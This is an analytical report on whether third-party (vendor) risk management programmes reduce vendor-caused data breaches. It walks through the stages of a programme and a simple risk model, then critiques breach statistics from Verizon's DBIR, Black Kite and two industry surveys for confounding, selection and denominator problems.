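# Evidence on whether third-party risk management reduces vendor-caused breaches

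## What vendor risk programmes do and how they could prevent breaches

Third-party risk management (TPRM) is how a company tries to limit the harm its suppliers can cause. A bank, for example, may pay one firm to run its payroll and another to host its email, and let a maintenance contractor log in to its network. Each of these vendors, or third parties, gives an attacker a way to reach the bank's data or systems without attacking the bank directly. Under TPRM, the bank lists its vendors, checks their security, writes security terms into their contracts, monitors them while the contracts run, and removes their access when the contracts end.

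Companies run vendor risk programmes partly because regulators expect them to. NYDFS's *Guidance on Managing Risks Related to Third-Party Service Providers* (2025), a letter from New York State's financial regulator to the firms it supervises, cites their growing reliance on outside providers with access to their systems or nonpublic information. Third parties had some involvement in 48% of the breaches in Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026), a yearly analysis of incidents from almost a hundred contributing organisations.

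None of that shows whether the routine reduces vendor-caused breaches, which is the outcome that matters. A vendor-caused breach is a loss of a customer's data, or of control over its systems, that would not have happened without a failure at a vendor.

### One vendor, from listing to exit

In a hypothetical case, a regional bank wants to hire a payroll company. The company will store the names, salaries and account numbers of the bank's staff, and will log in to the bank's personnel system every month to fetch hours worked. The bank will also install a small program from the company on one of its servers.

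The bank starts by entering the payroll company in an inventory of all its vendors, because a vendor missing from the list won't be assessed. *Interagency Guidance on Third-Party Relationships*, which three US bank regulators (the Federal Reserve, FDIC and OCC) issued in June 2023, treats a complete inventory as part of sound practice. The guidance does not have the force of law, but bank examiners do review how banks manage their vendors.

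The customer next ranks its vendors, since a bank with hundreds of them cannot examine them all closely. NIST (2024), the US government's standards agency, suggests three criteria: how much the business depends on the supplier, how sensitive the data is, and how much access the supplier has to the customer's systems. The payroll company scores high on each. The Center for Internet Security (CIS), a non-profit that publishes a widely used list of security controls, advises customers to review the ranking at least once a year. CIS also warns that rankings can go wrong because companies put a lot of scrutiny into the large cloud hosts, while smaller firms are often the greater risk.

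The bank then assesses the payroll company. Usually it sends a security questionnaire, in which the vendor reports whether it encrypts stored data, how fast it installs security patches, and whether its staff need a second proof of identity besides a password (multi-factor authentication, or MFA). The vendor may also provide an attestation, a statement by an outside assessor that it meets a stated set of controls. A common form is the System and Organization Controls (SOC) report. The bank regulators advise checking whether the scope of such a report is relevant to the service the bank is buying. NIST lists self-attestation, conformance to known standards, certification and inspection as possible evidence. Inspection is much stronger evidence than self-attestation because someone has checked the vendor's controls rather than taking its word.

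This step is also hard for vendors. Many face customer audits several times a month, each with a different checklist, according to CIS. Some vendors refuse to share what a customer asks for. When the customer is a bank, the Federal Reserve, FDIC and OCC suggest that it find other information, add its own controls or monitoring, or consider a different vendor.

If the bank goes ahead, it negotiates a contract. Useful security terms include a right to audit and to demand fixes, prompt notice of any breach, limits on subcontracting, and the return or destruction of data when the relationship ends. The limits on subcontracting matter because the payroll company has its own suppliers, called the bank's fourth parties, and the bank has no contract with them. A small bank facing a large provider's standard contract may win few of these terms. Regulators advise it to understand the risk that remains,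 and then accept it, negotiate jointly with other banks or go elsewhere.

Access limits are measures the bank applies to its own systems. The payroll company gets one account, with MFA, that can read only the hours-worked records. Its program runs on a server that cannot reach the rest of the bank's network. If a thief steals the vendor's password, these limits restrict what the thief can do with it.

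During the contract, bank staff monitor the vendor by reading new audit reports and watching for breaches, financial trouble, or a change of subcontractors. They also test the bank's own controls and visit vendors that provide higher-risk services. When the contract ends, the bank offboards the vendor. CIS's safeguard 15.7 gives three examples of offboarding steps: deactivating the vendor's accounts, stopping the data flows, and securely disposing of the data that the vendor still holds. If the bank forgets to deactivate an account, the login keeps working with nobody monitoring it.

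The law firm Alston & Bird counts four stages of TPRM in the New York letter, the bank regulators list five, and CIS has seven safeguards for managing service providers. None of the three makes limiting vendors' access a separate stage, although CIS covers it under other controls. Bank of America's *How to manage third-party cyber-risk across your organization* comes closer, since one of its seven steps is to find out who uses critical data and set controls to protect it. So a company can complete every stage of a TPRM programme and still leave its vendors with more access than they need, particularly if different people send the questionnaires and set account permissions.

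### Three kinds of vendor-caused breach

The payroll company could cause the bank a breach in three ways, which correspond roughly to three categories in Verizon's report.

An attacker can steal data held by a vendor, for example by breaking into a payroll company and copying a bank's staff records, without touching the bank's own network. Verizon's example is the campaign against customers of Snowflake, a cloud data company, in which attackers used stolen customer accounts to get at data on the platform. Verizon counts this as third-party involvement, but if the attackers used the customers' own passwords, it is arguable whether the vendor failed at all.

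**An attacker can enter through the vendor's access** by breaking into the payroll company and using its connection or login to get inside the bank. Attackers got into the US retailer Target this way more than a decade ago, using a vendor's network connection.

**Attackers can compromise software that the vendor supplies.** They tamper with the payroll company's program, which the bank then installs. The standard example is SolarWinds, a maker of network software, where attackers put a back door in its product. Verizon's category is wider because it also includes attacks that exploit ordinary flaws in vendors' products.

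Real incidents can combine these. Drift, a tool from the company Salesloft, uses digital tokens to access customers' Salesforce accounts. Attackers obtained these tokens from Salesloft and used them to copy the customers' data, which Salesforce held.

Each step of a programme works against some kinds of breach and not others. Isolating parts of the bank's network is the key defence when an attacker enters through the vendor's access, but it does not protect records held on the payroll company's computers. For those, the bank has to rely on the vendor's security, on sending less data, and on the login settings of any account it has with the vendor. If a vendor's software is compromised, a questionnaire is unlikely to reveal a back door that the vendor has not found itself, but running the software on an isolated server can limit the damage.

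### How a programme could lower the number

The causal chain has two links. Attackers compromise a vendor, and then the compromise reaches the customer. For each vendor *i*, let *pᵢ* be the chance of the first event within a year, and *aᵢ* the chance of the second given the first. Then:

expected vendor-caused breaches a year = *p₁a₁* + *p₂a₂* + … , summed over all vendors

The sum holds even if one attack campaign hits many vendors at once, because expected values add whether or not the breaches are independent. Clustering only makes the yearly totals vary more. Risk analysts use a similar split. The FAIR Institute's *FAIR Cyber Risk Management Framework* (2025) divides loss frequency into how often threats occur and how susceptible the target is.

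A programme can therefore drop vendors, lower *p* or lower *a*. The figures below are illustrative, not estimates for any real company.

| Change | Vendors | *p* | *a* | Expected breaches a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 500 | 2% | 30% | 3.0 |
| Drop 50 vendors | 450 | 2% | 30% | 2.7 |
| Assessments cut *p* by a tenth | 500 | 1.8% | 30% | 2.7 |
| Access limits halve *a* | 500 | 2% | 15% | 1.5 |

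Assessments might cut *p* by only a tenth because a questionnaire makes a vendor safer only if it exposes a real weakness that attackers would have used, the customer presses for a fix, and the vendor makes it. Suppose that assessments expose a serious weakness at 40% of vendors, that half of those vendors fix it, and that the fix halves their risk. The average *p* then falls by 10% (0.4 × 0.5 × 0.5). Customers can also lower *p* by refusing to hire the worst vendors. This needs no cooperation from those vendors, but it works only if customers can tell bad vendors from good ones by their answers.

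The customer has more direct control over *a*, because it sets the permissions on its own systems. Still, halving *a* across all 500 vendors is ambitious. Where a vendor holds the customer's data, *a* may be close to 1 whatever the customer does with its own network.

Averages also hide the differences between vendors that make ranking them useful. Suppose that 100 of the 500 vendors have deep access, with *a* at 90%, and the other 400 have little, with *a* at 15%. The total is still 3.0 breaches a year, but dropping 50 deep-access vendors would prevent 0.9 of them, compared with 0.15 for dropping 50 low-access vendors.

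The formula covers the number of breaches but does not account for their size. Breach-notice clauses and rehearsed response plans may be worth having because they reduce the damage from breaches without changing how many occur.

### The causal question

Suppose the bank runs its programme for a year and suffers two vendor-caused breaches. The programme's effect is the difference between those two and the number the bank would have suffered that year without it. Nobody can observe the second number. Statisticians call this the fundamental problem of causal inference, a name that *Introduction to causal inference* credits to Holland (1986). The textbook *Causal Inference* (2024) gives the example of Zeus, a patient who dies after a heart transplant. To know whether the transplant killed him, we would need to know whether he would have lived without it.

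Researchers can sometimes estimate the average effect over many firms instead. *Causal Inference* describes two assumptions behind such estimates that are doubtful for TPRM. The first is that the treatment comes in a single version. "Has a TPRM programme" can mean a yearly spreadsheet or a staff of engineers, and *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?* (2024), a review of 18 studies of security controls, found that how firms implemented a control seemed to matter more than whether they had it. The second is that one firm's treatment does not affect another's outcome. If the payroll company turns on MFA because our bank insisted, its other customers benefit too, including those that never sent a questionnaire. Comparing the bank with those customers would then understate the effect of the bank's programme.

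Three further problems arise whenever someone compares firms that have programmes with firms that do not.

*Confounding* means that a third factor, such as size or budget, affects both the programme and the number of breaches. The review cites data in which 69% of ransomware victims with MFA paid the ransom, against 81% of those without. MFA has no obvious effect on recovery from ransomware, so a likely explanation is that firms with MFA are better run in general. Confounding can also make good security look bad. Financial firms invest in the top controls and still suffer many attacks, because criminals target them more. *SoK*, by Woods and Böhme, shows how simple statistics can link higher security spending to more compromise. Once researchers account for threat and exposure, better security does help to explain which firms avoid compromise.

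*Reverse causation* means that breaches lead firms to build programmes, so the two appear together. Researchers can test for it if they know when each happened. *The Information Content of Sarbanes-Oxley in Predicting Security Breaches* (2018) linked adverse audit opinions on US companies' internal controls to more frequent breaches. To test for reverse causation, it then examined whether auditors became more critical in the years after a breach, using 213 breaches at large firms.

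*Selection* means that the firms or breaches in a dataset differ systematically from those outside it. The same paper mentions an estimate that only 3–30% of breaches are ever reported. TPRM can also affect which breaches are recorded, because a bank with good monitoring and firm notice clauses will hear about vendor breaches that a careless bank never learns of, and so may record more of them.

Chance variation could also easily hide a real but modest benefit from questionnaires. If breaches occur independently, a study with the usual standards (a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect) would need roughly 500 firm-years in each group to distinguish 3.0 breaches a year from 2.7, but only about 16 to distinguish 3.0 from 1.5. If breaches were a tenth as common, both sample sizes would need to be ten times larger.

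### Which evidence answers it best

From strongest to weakest, for the question of whether a whole programme reduces breaches:

1. **Randomised trials.** Chance decides who gets the programme, which removes confounding and reverse causation. *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?* found no such trial of any security control among its 18 studies.
2. **Imposed standards.** A regulator or a powerful customer makes suppliers meet a standard by a certain date. The suppliers did not choose the moment, so a before-and-after comparison with suppliers outside the rule can be informative, mostly about *p*.
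3. **Statistical studies** that match security practices to breach records from a separate source. These depend on how well the researchers adjust for size, sector and threat.
4. **Incident comparisons** between customers of the same breached vendor. The vendor's failure is common to all of them, so differences in harm bear on *a*. They cannot reveal anything about *p*.
5. **Surveys** in which the same people rate their programme and report their breaches. All three problems apply, and so does wishful self-assessment.
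6. **Case reports.** A good one establishes how an attacker got through and which step failed, but it has no comparison group.
7. **Breach counts.** They measure the size of the problem. Breaches that a programme prevented do not appear in them.

This order of evidence is not rigid. For access limits alone, a careful comparison of incidents may be more useful than a large statistical study that never measured who had access to what. The mechanism also matters. The review of 18 studies defends correlational evidence where technical understanding supports it, and it is much easier to explain how disabling an account stops an intruder than how completing a questionnaire does.

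## Breach counts and the share that involve third parties

Verizon's annual Data Breach Investigations Report (DBIR) gives the share of breaches that involved a third party. That share has roughly tripled in two editions. The rise can't show that companies need third-party risk management (TPRM), as some commentators claim, or that TPRM has failed, as others do. The main reason is that the figures are shares of recorded breaches, which can rise for reasons unrelated to vendors.

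| Edition | Period | Breaches analysed | Third-party involvement | Errors by staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Nov 2022 – Oct 2023 | 10,626 | 15% | 25% |
| 2025 | Nov 2023 – Oct 2024 | 12,195 | 30% | 12% |
| 2026 | Nov 2024 – Oct 2025 | over 22,000 | 48% | 8% |

### What Verizon counts as third-party involvement

Verizon's *2024 Data Breach Investigations Report* introduced the measure with a deliberately broad definition. It covers the three kinds of vendor-caused breach described earlier, plus attacks that exploit an ordinary vulnerability in a vendor's software. A break-in at a partner's building would also count. Verizon left out attacks on badly configured software because the customer's own administrators may have configured it. The definition has hardly changed since.

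*Supply Chain Breaches Up 68% Year Over Year, According to DBIR* (2024), from the trade publication Dark Reading, argues that the rise from 9% to 15% in the 2024 edition had "as much to do with accounting as attacking", because Verizon had just widened its definition to include software vulnerabilities. The wider definition does raise the level of the figure, but it probably doesn't explain the rise. Verizon charted the new measure over several years, so the 9% seems to use the wider definition too.

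In the 2026 edition, attackers got in by exploiting a software vulnerability in 31% of the breaches that did not come from staff errors or insider misuse. That is about 6,200 breaches, or 28% of the whole dataset. Verizon counts most of these as third-party breaches, so flaws in products that the victims ran themselves probably account for between 14 and 28 of the 48 percentage points of third-party involvement. By the same calculation, exploited vulnerabilities made up 16% of the 2025 edition's dataset. Their share therefore rose by about 12 points while third-party involvement rose by 18, so they could explain up to two-thirds of the increase.

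Whether these breaches count as vendor-caused is debatable. Alex Pinto, a co-author of the DBIR, told Dark Reading that such flaws looked like a vendor management problem as well as a patching problem. Verizon (2025) acknowledges that not every definition would include them, but compares the flaws to defective raw materials, for which any manufacturer would blame the supplier. The comparison is partly persuasive, since the breaches could not have happened without the flaws.

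But software customers can often fix a flaw by installing an update, while a manufacturer usually can't repair a bad batch of steel. Verizon found that organisations had fully fixed only 26% of the vulnerabilities on a US government list of flaws that attackers are known to use in 2025. The median time to a full fix was 43 days. Nearly half of the listed flaws with recent attack activity were attacked almost daily, and four-fifths of those dated from before 2024, which gave customers about two years to patch them. A bank breached through a two-year-old flaw needed a better patching team, and sending the software maker another security questionnaire would not have prevented the breach.

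### Other counts of the same year

Other organisations get very different totals because they count different things. BriefGlance's *Third-Party Breach Report Reveals Growing Supply Chain Vulnerabilities* (2026) summarises a count by Black Kite, which assesses vendors' security. Black Kite identified 136 major vendor incidents in 2025, which affected 719 companies that it could name and an estimated 26,000 that it could not. The total for 2025 is therefore 136, 719 or nearly 27,000, depending on whether one counts breached vendors, named customers or all customers. Verizon's 48% would come to about 10,700 breaches if it applies to Verizon's whole dataset.

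These totals differ because the sources count breaches differently, not because any of them is wrong. Black Kite starts from a vendor incident and looks for the customers it harmed. Verizon collects breaches from contributors, including police forces, forensic firms and insurers, then checks whether a third party was involved. Its total also includes breaches involving the software flaws discussed above.

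The Identity Theft Resource Center (ITRC), a US non-profit, tracks reported data compromises of every kind. ITRC's *H1 2025 Data Breach Analysis* (2025) counts 1,732 in the first half of 2025, which is 55% of the total for all of 2024, but the number of notices sent to victims reached only 12% of the 2024 total. ITRC names supply chains as a major route for attacks but complains that breach notices are increasingly ambiguous. When a notice leaves out how the attackers got in, outsiders cannot tell whether a vendor was involved.

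### Changes in the sample

Verizon uses a convenience sample, made up of breaches that its contributors happened to have and some that became public. It does not claim that the sample represents all breaches. The sample's bias also changed over time, so trends in the sample may not reflect trends in breaches overall.

For the 2024 edition, Verizon added contributors that receive mandatory breach notifications. They supplied many cases of staff errors, such as data sent to the wrong person. Most errors of that kind involve no vendor, so the added cases lowered the third-party share. Errors then fell from 25% of breaches to 8% over the next two editions, which pushed the share back up. If no error breach involved a third party, excluding them all changes the third-party share across the three editions from 15%, 30% and 48% to about 20%, 34% and 52%, so most of the rise remains.

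The change in the 2026 edition is harder to correct for. According to its *2025 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2025), Verizon included only a sample of the available ransomware cases so that they would not dominate the data. A year later, Verizon could collect more cases in bulk from big extortion and espionage campaigns and from ransomware groups' activity, and the number of breaches it counted rose by more than 80%. Big campaigns often exploit one widely used product or one shared vendor, and the third-party measure counts breaches of this kind.

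The published figures don't rule out the possibility that the third-party share rose between the two editions only because more breaches were collected, with no change in the world. If the 2026 dataset were the old one plus some 10,000 newly collected breaches, and 70% of those involved third parties, the overall share would go from 30% to 48%. There is no evidence that this happened, and many of the year's best-known attacks did involve vendors.

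The overall third-party share also depends on the mix of industries in the dataset. Verizon's *2026 DBIR Executive Summary* (2026) reports that third parties were involved in 61% of breaches in manufacturing, 40% in education, 34% in finance and 32% in healthcare. The dataset has 2,713 manufacturing breaches and 1,438 healthcare breaches, which together give a share of 51%. If those two totals were swapped, the combined share would fall to 42%, even though the share within each industry stayed the same.

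The low figure for finance may reflect how the industry is attacked rather than the success of TPRM, even though bank regulators have pushed vendor oversight hard. Exploited vulnerabilities started 38% of breaches in manufacturing, compared with 22% in finance and 20% in healthcare, and most exploits count as third-party involvement. Verizon also warns that industries differ in what they have to report.

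### Why the share can rise when programmes work

Even in a perfect sample, the share of breaches that vendors cause can rise if they cause no more breaches than before. Suppose an economy has 1,000 breaches in a year, and vendors cause 300 of them, or 30%. The next year, companies get much better at stopping attacks on their own systems, and the other breaches fall from 700 to 325. Vendors still cause 300, but their share is now 300 out of 625, or 48%. Verizon's figure rose by the same amount.

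Several other histories lead to the same number:

| What happened | Vendor-caused | Other | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting year | 300 | 700 | 30% |
| Companies defend their own systems better | 300 | 325 | 48% |
| Vendor-caused breaches more than double | 646 | 700 | 48% |
| TPRM prevents a fifth of them, and other defences improve faster | 240 | 260 | 48% |
| Investigators recognise 180 cases they used to miss | 480 | 520 | 48% |

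In the fourth row TPRM is a success, and anyone looking only at the share would call it a failure.

The share of breaches caused by vendors depends only on the ratio of vendor-caused breaches to other breaches. When the share rose from 30% to 48%, that ratio rose from 0.43 to 0.92, a factor of about 2.15. Vendor-caused breaches may have multiplied by 2.15, other breaches may have fallen by more than half, or the change may have been a mixture of the two.

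The DBIR contains an example of this effect in the opposite direction. People inside the victim organisation caused a smaller share of breaches in the 2025 edition than in the previous one. Verizon attributes this to an increase in almost everything else, so the smaller share is not evidence that staff had become more careful.

Both kinds of breach increased in Verizon's dataset. If the percentages apply to all the breaches, third-party cases rose from about 3,700 to 10,700 and the others from about 8,500 to 11,600. But these totals depend on how many cases Verizon managed to collect, so they are a poor measure of how many breaches took place.

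### The missing denominators

In an appendix to Verizon's report, cyber risk specialist Tony Martin-Vegue explains a common misreading of its statistics. Ransomware was present in 48% of breaches (coincidentally the same figure as for third parties), but this does not mean that an organisation has a 48% chance of suffering a ransomware attack. The dataset includes only attacks that succeeded, were noticed and became known to a contributor. Calculating the risk would also require data on companies that had no breach, which the dataset leaves out.

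The DBIR also does not set its breach figures against a count of vendors. Verizon links the rise in third-party breaches to companies' growing reliance on outside services and software, which is plausible. The hypothetical company from earlier has 500 vendors, each with a 0.6% chance a year of a breach that reaches the company, so it expects 3.0 vendor-caused breaches a year. If it grows to 800 vendors while a good TPRM programme cuts the chance to 0.45%, it expects 3.6 breaches a year, even though each vendor is a quarter less likely to cause one.

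That programme did well if its job was to make each vendor safer, but if its job was to keep the company's losses down, someone should perhaps have questioned the 300 new vendors. An evaluation therefore needs to measure breaches both per vendor and per company.

A third possible denominator is the number of connections. One vendor may hold a single mailing list while another has administrator logins to forty systems, but each adds one to a count of vendors. If companies give their existing vendors more access each year, the risk per vendor will rise even if the vendors' security stays the same.

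Better attribution can also raise the third-party share. Early in an investigation, a company may know only that somebody logged in with a valid password. If the password later turns out to have come from a vendor, the breach is reclassified as a third-party one. More breaches will be reclassified this way as forensic work improves and disclosure rules require more detail. But the vague notices that ITRC complains about can lower the share, and it isn't clear which effect has been larger lately.

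It isn't clear which breaches Verizon counts in the total when it calculates the 30% share. A chart in the 2025 edition sorts 2,360 third-party breaches by type of attack, which is only 19% of the 12,195 breaches in the dataset. Verizon normally leaves records marked "unknown" out of its sample sizes, so the 30% may be a share of the roughly 7,900 breaches for which someone recorded whether a third party was involved. If so, the share also depends on how often contributors fill in that field, and on whether they fill it in more often when a vendor is to blame.

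### One vendor, many victims

Investigators put the number of victim organisations in the 2024 Snowflake attacks at around 165, according to Verizon. The attacks were a single campaign by one group against one platform, but a dataset organised by victim could count that campaign up to 165 times.

Suppose that 60 vendors suffer a breach in one year and each breach harms five customers, making 300 vendor-caused breaches. The next year only 50 vendors suffer one, but they are bigger and each breach harms 13 customers, making 650. If there are 700 other breaches each year, the vendor-caused share rises from 30% to 48% even though the number of breached vendors falls by a sixth. Customers are worse off in the second year because more of them rely on the same few suppliers, not because vendors in general have become careless.

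Black Kite found 5.28 named victims per vendor breach in 2025, the highest average it has recorded. The average counts only the companies Black Kite could name, so it would rise if more victims came forward, even if breaches affected no more companies than before. If the estimate of 26,000 unnamed victims is roughly right, the true average is closer to 200.

A single flaw in a popular product can also add hundreds of victims to one edition and none to the next. And 165 breaches through one platform are much weaker evidence about vendors' security than one breach at each of 165 vendors would be. Verizon's error margin for its breach figures, less than one percentage point, reflects sample size and does not account for breaches that share a cause.

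### The two opposite conclusions

The 48% figure shows that vendors are involved in many recorded breaches, which is a good reason to want a way to prevent them. National Law Review (2026) concludes that the figure confirms the importance of third-party risk management (TPRM). But the figure is not evidence that TPRM prevents breaches, just as the large share of deaths caused by heart disease is not evidence that a particular heart drug works.

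A measure that stopped every breach in Verizon's third-party category and affected nothing else would remove 48% of the breaches in the dataset. The most that TPRM could prevent as companies usually practise it is much less, because so many of these breaches came through flaws that the customers had not patched.

Black Kite's *The 2026 DBIR Is a Verdict on Traditional Third-Party Risk Programs* (2026) draws the opposite conclusion in its title. Black Kite has a commercial interest in that conclusion, though that alone doesn't make it wrong. The 48% combines companies with good programmes, bad ones and none, so it can't be used to compare them.

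Black Kite also describes the third parties in these breaches as ones the reader doesn't control. That is true, but it misleadingly suggests that customers have no control over the breaches. Verizon found that many of the widely reported cloud incidents in 2025 resulted from missing MFA, logins that nobody had changed, or accounts with more access than they needed. Under most cloud contracts, the customer is largely responsible for those settings.

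The breach counts support a much weaker version of the pessimistic argument, that TPRM as companies practise it today is not close to a complete defence. If nearly all companies had programmes and the programmes stopped nearly all vendor-caused breaches, investigators would not keep finding thousands of cases. Hardly anyone claims otherwise, and the useful question is whether TPRM prevents a tenth of these breaches, half of them, or none.

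### What a usable rate would need

To calculate a usable rate, researchers would need to start with a fixed group of companies, including those that had no breach. They would need to know how many vendors each company had, what those vendors could access, and what the company's TPRM programme looked like before any breach occurred. They could then report vendor-caused breaches per 1,000 vendor relationships per year, alongside the number per company. They would need to count breaches involving unpatched software separately.

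Researchers would also have to record vendor incidents separately from the customers they harmed. They could then estimate the two quantities in the earlier formula, the chance *p* that attackers compromise a vendor and the chance *a* that the compromise then reaches a customer. Black Kite already has half the data needed. Dividing its 136 incidents by the number of vendors it was monitoring would give a rough value for *p*, and dividing the number of customers harmed by the total number of customers of those 136 vendors would give a rough value for *a*.

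The count would also have to wait for late disclosures. Black Kite found a median delay of 73 days before disclosure, so a tally on 31 December would miss more than half of the incidents from the previous ten weeks.

The 2026 DBIR contains one set of vendor data with a proper denominator. A research partner gave Verizon records from inside vendors' cloud systems, with 7,513 cases of missing or faulty MFA, and Verizon tracked how long each stayed open. Vendors fixed half of them within about a month, but roughly a third lingered, and only 23% of the vendors fixed all their cases. Vendors took almost eight months to fix half of the weak passwords and excessive permissions. The data covers weaknesses, not breaches, and doesn't show whether vendors moved faster when a customer pressed them. If they did, that would be direct evidence that assessments can lower *p*.

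Insurers are probably best placed to calculate a real breach rate, because they know which policyholders made no claim. For now, the easiest way to include companies without breaches is to survey companies directly. In several surveys, firms have reported both how good their programmes are and how many vendor breaches they have had.

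## Surveys that compare stronger and weaker programmes

Surveys of the people who run TPRM programmes can compare breach rates at firms with stronger and weaker programmes. A 2018 survey found much lower breach rates at firms with stronger programmes. A larger 2026 survey seems to show that firms satisfied with their vendor assessments suffer breaches about as often as other firms. Neither result is enough to establish whether TPRM works.

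### Practices at firms with and without a breach

Ponemon Institute's *Data Risk in the Third-Party Ecosystem* (2018) surveyed 1,038 IT and security staff in the US and UK over two weeks that summer. Opus, which sells software for managing compliance and supplier risk, sponsored the survey. Of the respondents, 42% said a breach at a vendor had led to misuse of their company's sensitive information in the past year, 36% said this had not happened, and 22% did not know.

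The institute compared the firms without a breach, which it called "high-performing", with the other firms. Half of the high-performing firms evaluated the security and privacy practices of all vendors before hiring them, against 31% of the others. They were also more likely to keep an inventory of the vendors that hold their data (45% against 22%) and to say that they often reviewed their vendor policies (65% against 17%).

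These percentages run in the wrong direction for a company that is deciding whether to evaluate its vendors. They give the share of breach-free firms that evaluate, while the company wants to know how many of the firms that evaluate go on to have a breach. Bayes' rule converts one into the other:

P(breach | evaluates) = P(evaluates | breach) × P(breach) ÷ [P(evaluates | breach) × P(breach) + P(evaluates | no breach) × P(no breach)]

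In a hypothetical sample of 1,000 firms, 420 had a breach, 360 had none, and 220 did not know whether they had had one and are excluded.

| | Evaluate all vendors | Do not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had a vendor breach | 31% of 420 = 130 | 290 | 420 |
| Had none | 50% of 360 = 180 | 180 | 360 |
| Total | 310 | 470 | 780 |
| Breach rate | 130 ÷ 310 = 42% | 290 ÷ 470 = 62% | 54% |

The breach rate is about a third lower at firms that evaluate all their vendors. The same calculation gives larger gaps for the other items. Respondents answered yes or no to the first five items below and rated how much they agreed with the last four.

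| Item | Firms without a breach | Firms with one | Breach rate if yes | Breach rate if not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluates all vendors beforehand | 50% | 31% | 42% | 62% |
| Has an inventory of vendors that hold its data | 45% | 22% | 36% | 62% |
| Inventory also covers vendors' own suppliers | 23% | 12% | 38% | 57% |
| Vendors report when they pass data on | 38% | 18% | 36% | 61% |
| Reports regularly to the board | 53% | 25% | 35% | 65% |
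| Vendor risk is a priority | 60% | 33% | 39% | 66% |
| Has sufficient resources | 60% | 15% | 23% | 71% |
| Reviews vendor policies often | 65% | 17% | 23% | 73% |
| Vendors' safeguards can prevent a breach | 59% | 25% | 33% | 68% |

All of this assumes that "the other firms" are those that had a breach in the past year, but the report is unclear about that. The text compares firms that avoided a breach in the past 12 months "or ever" with firms that had one, whereas the chart, according to its caption, compares high performers with the overall sample.

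The caption can't be right, because 40% of the overall sample evaluates all vendors, not 31%. The groups are probably split by whether a firm had a breach in the past year. If they were split by whether a firm had ever had a breach, the two breach rates would be 53% and 72%. But 42% of the whole sample reviews its policies often, and the "ever" split fits that figure only if practically every firm that was unsure about its breach history also reviews its policies often. With the past-year split, about half of the unsure firms would have to, which is believable.

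### Other explanations of the gap

The Ponemon Institute presents these practices as the reason why the high performers avoided a breach. The survey can't support that.

The institute screened out firms without a programme, so the survey only compares programmes that differ in some details, and those details are often thin. Among firms that evaluate all their vendors, 62% do so by getting a signature on a contract, 39% require a security questionnaire, and 12% assess the vendors' practices themselves. That last group is about 5% of the whole sample. A signed contract seems unlikely to cut breaches by a third.

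The number of vendors could produce the whole gap on its own. Suppose 500 firms have 100 vendors each and another 500 have 400 each. Every vendor has a 0.36% chance a year of causing its customer a breach, independently of the others, and evaluating vendors doesn't change that chance. In a given year, about 30% of the firms with 100 vendors would have at least one vendor-caused breach, compared with 76% of the firms with 400.

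Evaluating *all* vendors is much easier with a short list, so suppose that 60% of firms with few vendors do it and 20% of those with many. The breach rate is then 42% for firms that evaluate all their vendors and 61% for firms that don't. These rates almost exactly match the survey's, even though the example assumes that evaluation has no effect. Vendor numbers varied more in the survey than in this example. Of the firms with an inventory, 16% listed 50 vendors or fewer and 19% listed more than 1,000. The institute did not adjust the comparison for number of vendors, firm size or industry.

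Timing is another problem, because 53% of the firms that reported a breach said they had since changed their programme. Their answers describe the programme after the change, so they don't show what it was like when the breach happened. If the changes were improvements, this bias makes TPRM look less effective, and the gap before the breaches was wider than the one in the table. But firms also learn from a breach what their programme was missing, which could bias the comparison the other way. A company that has just had a breach through an unlisted vendor is unlikely to call its inventory comprehensive, while a company with the same inventory and no breach may still do so.

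This is made worse because the same person reports both the programme and the breach. The last item in the table is hardly a practice. Anyone whose vendor has just lost the company's data will doubt that vendors' safeguards can prevent a breach, whatever the programme was like. The gap between the two groups of firms averages 20 percentage points on the five yes-or-no items and 39 points on the four opinion items, which ask for agreement. Hindsight would produce that pattern, since respondents can revise their opinions more easily than the facts they report. The most impressive result, on frequent policy reviews, comes from an opinion item.

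Another 220 firms did not know whether they had had a breach. Since 40% of the whole sample evaluates all vendors, about 90 of these firms must do so, and about 130 do not. Depending on how many of them had a breach, the true rate is between 33% and 55% for firms that evaluate all vendors and between 48% and 70% for the rest. These ranges overlap, so the missing answers alone could erase the gap, though only in an extreme case.

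Some firms counted as having no breach may have had one without hearing of it, since only 29% of respondents were confident that a vendor would tell them. If those firms mostly have weak programmes, the survey makes TPRM look less useful than it is.

The institute warns that people who did not respond may differ from those who did, that the mailing list may not be representative, and that respondents may not have answered accurately. Non-response matters a lot here because the final sample was only 3.9% of the people selected. Someone whose company recently had a vendor breach may be more likely to respond, or less likely if a lawyer has advised against it.

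Some of the biases would widen the gap and others would narrow it, so the true effect could be larger than the gap suggests, or zero. The survey is weak evidence that something about the high performers protects them. It gives no good reason to credit their vendor evaluation rather than shorter vendor lists or better management in general.

### Confident firms with many breaches

*State of Third-Party Risk Assessments 2026* (2026), from ProcessUnity, which sells TPRM software, appears to point the other way. The same institute surveyed 1,465 people who work on vendor risk in North America, Asia-Pacific, and Europe, the Middle East and Africa. The report divides organisations into large and small at 10,000 employees. Asked how effective their assessments were at making a vendor breach less likely, 66% of respondents at large organisations gave 7 or more out of 10, compared with 40% at small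 ones. Yet 89% of the large organisations and 92% of the small ones had at least one vendor breach in the past year, with an average of 12.

ProcessUnity concludes that confidence does not correlate with fewer incidents, but its published tables do not show how many breaches the confident respondents had. They report programme maturity, confidence and breaches separately. In its press release, ProcessUnity (2026) also describes the gap between confidence and results as widening, which one year's survey cannot show.

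The breach figures are also less reliable than they look, because respondents counted "data breaches or security incidents", a much wider category than in 2018. The 89% and 92% include everyone who did not answer "none", even those who were unsure. Without the unsure respondents, the figures are 83% and 89%.

The 89% and 92% may compare regions rather than sizes, because the breach table's column for small organisations is identical to its column for Asia-Pacific. The table that describes the respondents has the same problem, since 31% of the organisations in its "small" column have more than 10,000 employees. In the effectiveness ratings, the figures for small organisations and Asia-Pacific are not identical.

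Even if the figures are right, they could not show that assessments fail, because nearly every firm has at least one incident. If a firm expects 12 independent incidents a year, the chance of at least one is practically 100%. If an excellent programme halves the expected number to six, the chance is still 99.8%. The share of firms with at least one incident is therefore no use for judging a programme, because it barely changes even when the number of incidents halves.

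Comparing the number of incidents per vendor would be better, since large firms usually have more vendors. Even then, a lower rate at large firms could mean either that their assessments work or that they hire safer vendors.

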